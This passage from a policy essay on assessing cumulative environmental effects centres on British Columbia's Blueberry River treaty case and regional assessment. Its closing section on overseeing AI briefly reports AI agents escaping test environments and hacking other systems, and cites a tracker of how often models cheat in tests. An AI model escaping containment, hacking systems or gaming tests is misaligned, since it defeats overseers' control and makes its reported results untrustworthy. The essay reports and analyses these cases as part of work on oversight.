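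Blakley and Russell reviewed papers, which are not a random sample of assessments, and academics may prefer to write about failures. They also point out that much of the best practical work appears only in government and industry reports, which they did not cover. Their review is better evidence of what specialists find difficult than of how often assessments fail.

### A treaty broken by many permits

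The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, above a vast deposit of shale gas called the Montney. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, on the promise that they would stay as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. The treaty also let the government "take up" land for purposes such as mining and logging. Over the following decades, the province approved gas wells, roads, pipelines, clearcuts and dams across the territory, each under its own rules.

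Blueberry sued the province in March 2015. Earlier treaty cases had focused on a single permit or regulation, but Blueberry argued that the approvals had together broken the treaty. After about 160 days of hearings, Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia agreed in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021). Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) call this problem "piecemeal infringement" in the title of their paper, *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*.

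#### Measuring the disturbed land

Blueberry's main measurement was a simple computer calculation of the total land area within 250 or 500 metres of any industrial disturbance.

| Data | Within 250 m of a disturbance | Within 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| Regional dataset, September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

The 2018 dataset also counts trails, recreation sites and communities, so the rise from 73% to 85% doesn't measure two years of new development. The judge thought both figures were high enough that the choice between them made no difference.

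According to The Narwhal, the atlas recorded more than 110,000 km of roads, pipelines, power lines and seismic lines on less than 40,000 km² of land. That is at least 2.75 km of line per square kilometre. If the lines were parallel and evenly spaced, they would be about 360 metres apart.

The province objected that such figures exaggerate the damage, and the buffer does greatly increase the area counted. A road 10 metres wide covers one hectare per kilometre, but counts as 51 hectares with a 250-metre buffer on each side. The province added that people can still hunt in a clearcut. Besides the maps, the judge considered testimony from Blueberry members and wildlife experts, and found that moose, caribou and two smaller fur-bearing species had declined. The federal government's minimum for caribou is 65% undisturbed habitat, which gives a herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself. Government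 reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79% to 93% of one herd's range within the territory was already disturbed.

The province also pointed out that Blueberry members still hunted and trapped. When the chief testified that industry had ended the peaceful enjoyment of 80% of his family's trapline, the province replied that 20% remained. The Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected this argument. It found that members were travelling farther to hunt fewer animals, and that Blueberry did not have to lose its rights entirely for them to be infringed.

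Blueberry did not have to trace the loss of moose to particular wells. The defendant had approved all the development, so the court could hold it responsible for the total effect without dividing the blame among the companies.

#### "No one to tell"

The Supreme Court of British Columbia also examined why the province had not stopped sooner. In 2011, the Forest Practices Board, a public watchdog, had reported that methods for assessing cumulative effects existed, but that if an assessor found a problem there was "no one to tell". One official approved a clearcut and another approved a well, and neither was responsible for deciding whether one more project would be too many.

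The departments also kept separate data. Counting the roads in the northeast would have meant combining several datasets without knowing whether they were complete or counted some roads twice. Consultants spent about a year building the 2018 dataset for a regional assessment run by the province and several First Nations. Provincial officials testified that it was the best available, but the province's lawyers called it unreliable.

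The province had been working on a framework for cumulative effects since about 2010. It told its auditor general that assessments of forests, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose would be ready by autumn 2015. By summer 2020, it had finished only the grizzly bear assessment, and an official who used that assessment when setting a logging limit found no guidance on how to apply it. When a lawyer asked whether the framework had set any thresholds by 2014, the manager responsible said that it never sets them. The framework also did not change anyone's legal duties.

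#### The remedy, and what happened next

The judge made four declarations. The province had broken the treaty by permitting the cumulative damage, and it had taken up so much land that too little remained for Blueberry to exercise its rights meaningfully. The province could not keep authorising activities that broke the treaty or unjustifiably infringed those rights. Both sides had to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative damage. She suspended the ban on further authorisations for six months to give them time to negotiate, and left the design of the new system to them.

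New well licences in British Columbia's part of the Montney stopped in June 2021. Williams's Reuters article *British Columbia reaches deal with First Nations in Canada's Montney shale play* reported that a 2023 agreement would restart development but limit new disturbance from oil and gas. Blueberry River First Nations say the agreement also protects large areas from new industrial disturbance, and that consultation with their members informed the choice.

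The lawyers Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues (2024) explain in *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan* that Blueberry sued in July 2024 over the first plan made under the agreement. In *Purported approval of land use plan under 2023 Implementation Agreement disputed*, Blueberry accuses the province of wanting to approve development in a critical cultural area without a cap on new disturbance.

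Blueberry has used the cap to bargain as well as to block. In March 2025, Blueberry River First Nations (2025) announced an exemption from the cap for six permits held by the gas company Petronas. Two other permits failed because trapline holders had raised concerns, according to CJDC-TV's *Blueberry River First Nations grants new disturbance cap permits to Petronas*. The cap lets the people who bear the total disturbance make decisions about it, which the old permit system did not.

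Restoration has started more slowly. In July 2025, Blueberry River First Nations and the provincial energy regulator announced the first large restoration project that Blueberry would lead under the agreement. A year later, Blueberry described a native plant orchard as a source of plants for restoring industrial sites, according to The Canadian Press' *Blueberry First Nations says native plant orchard to help restore B.C. industry* (2026). Neither project has yet shown whether the moose will return.

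### A small waste site in Alberta

On 17 June 2026, Alberta's Court of Appeal considered cumulative effects in a case about one small project. Fort McMurray 468 First Nation wanted to appeal the approval of a 1.08-hectare oilfield waste site about 8 km from its most populous reserve. The First Nation argued that decades of oil sands development had pushed its members' rights close to a tipping point, and it cited *Yahey*.

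Alberta law allows such an appeal only from someone the decision "directly and adversely" affects. The energy regulator had found the First Nation's evidence too general because it described ways the site could do harm without showing that members used land near it. The court unanimously upheld that decision. Ignasiak, McDonough and Lazurko (2026), whose law firm represented the site's owner, write in *No Standing Without Specifics* that the judges held that earlier development does not by itself give anyone standing. It can help show how serious an effect is, but only after the First Nation has connected the particular approval to its rights.

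The two rulings are compatible, since *Yahey* concerned everything a province had approved and the Alberta case concerned who may appeal one approval. The Alberta rule also has a reasonable purpose. If past damage were enough to allow an appeal, anyone in a heavily developed region could appeal every permit, including those that don't affect them.

But the rule makes small projects very hard to challenge. With the 250-metre buffer used in *Yahey*, a square site of 1.08 hectares disturbs about 31 hectares, and a thousand such sites spaced well apart would disturb about 310 km². An opponent would have to produce specific evidence against each one. The alternative is to challenge the total, as Blueberry did, but that case took more than six years from filing to judgment. Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await Blueberry River First* says gas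 companies responded to the lawsuit with a surge of proposals, which the province quickly approved before the court ruled.

### Four functions of regulation

Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, divides the regulation of cumulative problems into four functions:

- conceptualisation, which means agreeing on what to protect, where its boundaries are and what condition is acceptable
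- information about that condition and everything that affects it
- intervention to keep the total within the acceptable range
- coordination among the governments and other groups whose work the first three tasks require

British Columbia had made some progress by 2018. Officials had chosen moose and grizzly bears as species to protect, but had not said how much decline was too much. The region also had a good map of disturbance. Intervention was the weakest part, and a better map would not have fixed it, because no official was required to refuse a new well on the basis of what others had already built.

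Coordination also needs rules, because the people who hold information often have reasons to withhold it. Nelson notes that governments have such reasons as well as companies, since they may want to avoid alarming the public or helping opponents of a project they favour. Agencies that do share may be unable to add up their results because they measured things differently.

### Regional assessment

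In a regional assessment, the government collects the data and writes the scenarios once, so proponents don't each have to repeat the work. Ideally, it also sets a limit on total effects. Each proponent then has to show only what its project would add and whether the total would stay within the limit.

Queensland does much of this for groundwater, where several companies extract gas from neighbouring areas. An independent public body, the Office of Groundwater Impact Assessment, models their combined effect. Nelson reports that companies use the office's models to work out their own projects' effects for impact assessments. This means companies don't have to guess their neighbours' plans and can't choose a model that understates their own project's effects.

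Duinker and Greig would ideally have used regional studies to replace the cumulative assessments done by project proponents. They thought this impractical in 2006 because the law required proponents' assessments and few regions had a planning process that could take over. They proposed keeping the requirement for large projects and relieving many small ones of most of the burden. One paper that Blakley and Russell reviewed goes further and argues that a project consistent with a good regional framework needs no cumulative study of its own. That would save money, but it relies on somebody keeping the framework up to date.

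### Checking the predictions

Monitoring after approval can catch an error before later projects repeat it. Suppose the assessor of the first power plant on the trout river predicts 0.9 degrees of warming, but the plant adds 1.2. The river warms to 18.2 °C, which the trout survive. If nobody checks and two more companies build the same design, the river reaches 17 + (3 × 1.2) = 20.6 °C, and the trout die out one plant earlier than expected. If the regulator finds the error after the first plant, it can require better cooling at the other two.

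To make predictions checkable, the assessor has to write ones that could turn out to be wrong, such as "no more than 0.9 degrees of warming in August, 500 metres downstream", because "minor warming" is too vague to test. The permit should also specify what happens if the measurement exceeds the prediction, since a regulator with no power to reopen the permit can only record the mistake. A control river is still necessary, because without one the company will attribute any excess warming to the weather.

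The company can measure its own outlet cheaply, but someone else should check the results and measure the river as a whole. Nelson gives examples of who might do this. Papua New Guinea places independent observers on fishing boats. In Namibia, local conservancies design and carry out their own wildlife monitoring, and the government combines their records, which go back many years. Australian law requires a peer-reviewed report on the Great Barrier Reef every five years, so its timing doesn't depend on the findings.

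Monitoring is a poor substitute for prediction where damage is permanent. Some kinds of groundwater pollution are practically impossible to clean up, so a regulator who waits for proof of pollution will act too late to prevent the damage.

### Cost, delay and plans that nobody uses

Regional assessment is expensive, and a government has to pay for it before knowing which projects will go ahead. But proponents' assessments cost money too. In an invented example, 40 companies each spend $200,000 on a cumulative effects chapter, for a total of $8 million and 40 partial answers. A regional study costing $5 million would be cheaper and probably better. Duinker and Greig suggest recovering the cost of a regional study by charging proponents that use its results.

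Delay is a stronger objection. The regional assessment in northeastern British Columbia had still not finished its main cumulative analysis in late 2020, and regulators kept issuing permits in the meantime. Stopping all development until the study is complete would protect the moose but would be hard on a company with a harmless project. A provisional cap on new disturbance is a better compromise. Nelson describes another method, which Montana uses for water. Where all the surface water is already claimed, anyone who wants to pump groundwater must prove in a technical report that they will offset any harm to a connected stream. Such a rule also gives applicants a reason to want the regional study finished.

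Many plans also go unused. Duinker and Greig cite a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in Ontario, that nobody put into practice, and British Columbia's grizzly bear assessment was hardly used either. This is a good argument against commissioning another report that isn't tied to a decision. Going back to project studies wouldn't solve the problem, because they had the same weakness. The province could name the official who must act on the findings and forbid new permits above the limit unless that official publishes reasons.

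In a guest commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cumulative Impacts* (2026), former US environmental adviser Robin Morris Collin similarly calls assessment a way to get from evidence to action. She wants unions and health workers involved because they see how exposures at work and at home combine. Involving them would also add people with a reason to press for a response.

### Who could see AI's total effect?

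Blueberry could sue one government that had issued all the permits and held most of the data. No single body approves every AI model, and competing companies hold the usage records. Several existing or proposed forms of oversight address part of this problem.

| Form of oversight | What it examines | Combined effects? | Who holds the usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of risk reports | One developer's models and safeguards | No | That developer |
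| European Commission | Each provider's compliance with EU law | Not routinely | Providers, but the Commission can request information |
| Gray Swan's tracker | How different models behave in the same tests | No | Developers and their customers |
| Incident databases | Reported failures of any system | Partly | Developers and the organisations using the systems |
| Amodei's proposed law | Each leading developer and its models | Only if inspectors pool their findings | Developers, with inspectors on site |

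Outside review deals with the problem of a company judging itself. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, it disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold. Someone who read only the report would not have learned of that disagreement. But separate reviews of five developers, however good, would not measure their combined effects, just as separate studies of five power plants would not. To estimate the total, the reviewers would need a common method and usage figures from every developer.

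The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can also request information from providers to check whether they comply. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach, so the Commission has grounds to ask how many people use a model. Each request still concerns one provider's duties. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases would examine each company's conduct rather than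 the combined effect of all AI agents on the internet.

Gray Swan, a security company, provides the common method that separate reviews lack. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) runs models from different developers through the same 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These are rates per run, like degrees of warming per plant, so the total also depends on how many tasks each model is given. Suppose people gave Astra 100 million tasks a month and Grok 4.7 one million. At the test rates, Astra would cheat 800,000 times and Grok 509,000 times, so Astra would add more to the total despite its much lower rate. Real tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat than the tests do, and only the developers and their customers know the number of tasks.

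Incident databases, such as the public AI Incident Database, start from harm rather than a particular model, so they can include failures by any developer's systems. They rely heavily on news reports and don't measure how much AI is used. If recorded incidents rise from 50 to 100 while use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, but the database would show only the doubling. They also miss harm that happens without an incident. For example, journalists don't report that a company didn't advertise a junior job, and an accurate bug report to curl is not a failure in itself.

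Amodei's November 2026 proposals would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for leading developers, place evaluators inside their companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Each measure applies to one developer or model at a time. The evaluators could be the most useful for assessing cumulative effects, because they could collect usage figures in the same format at every company. The law would have to give them that task and let them share the figures with a common office.

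Queensland's groundwater office is a good model for such a body. The new body could begin with curl, where measurement is easy. Companies that scan open-source software would tell it each month how many reports they planned to send to each project, and it would publish only the total for each project. If the total for curl exceeded what its team could handle, the companies would know before the overload happened. They would not have to reveal their methods or the flaws they had found. The count would omit individuals who use the same models unless the models' developers could estimate how many there are.

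Assessing AI's effects on youth hiring would require more sensitive data, including how much each employer uses AI and for what work, linked to its payroll records. National statistical offices are better placed than AI regulators to handle this data because they already collect confidential figures from competing companies and publish totals that don't identify anyone. Developers could report how much each business customer uses their models, but the statistical office would still need surveys to cover models that companies run on their own computers. The labour ministry would then need a duty to respond to the results, or no one would be responsible for acting on them.
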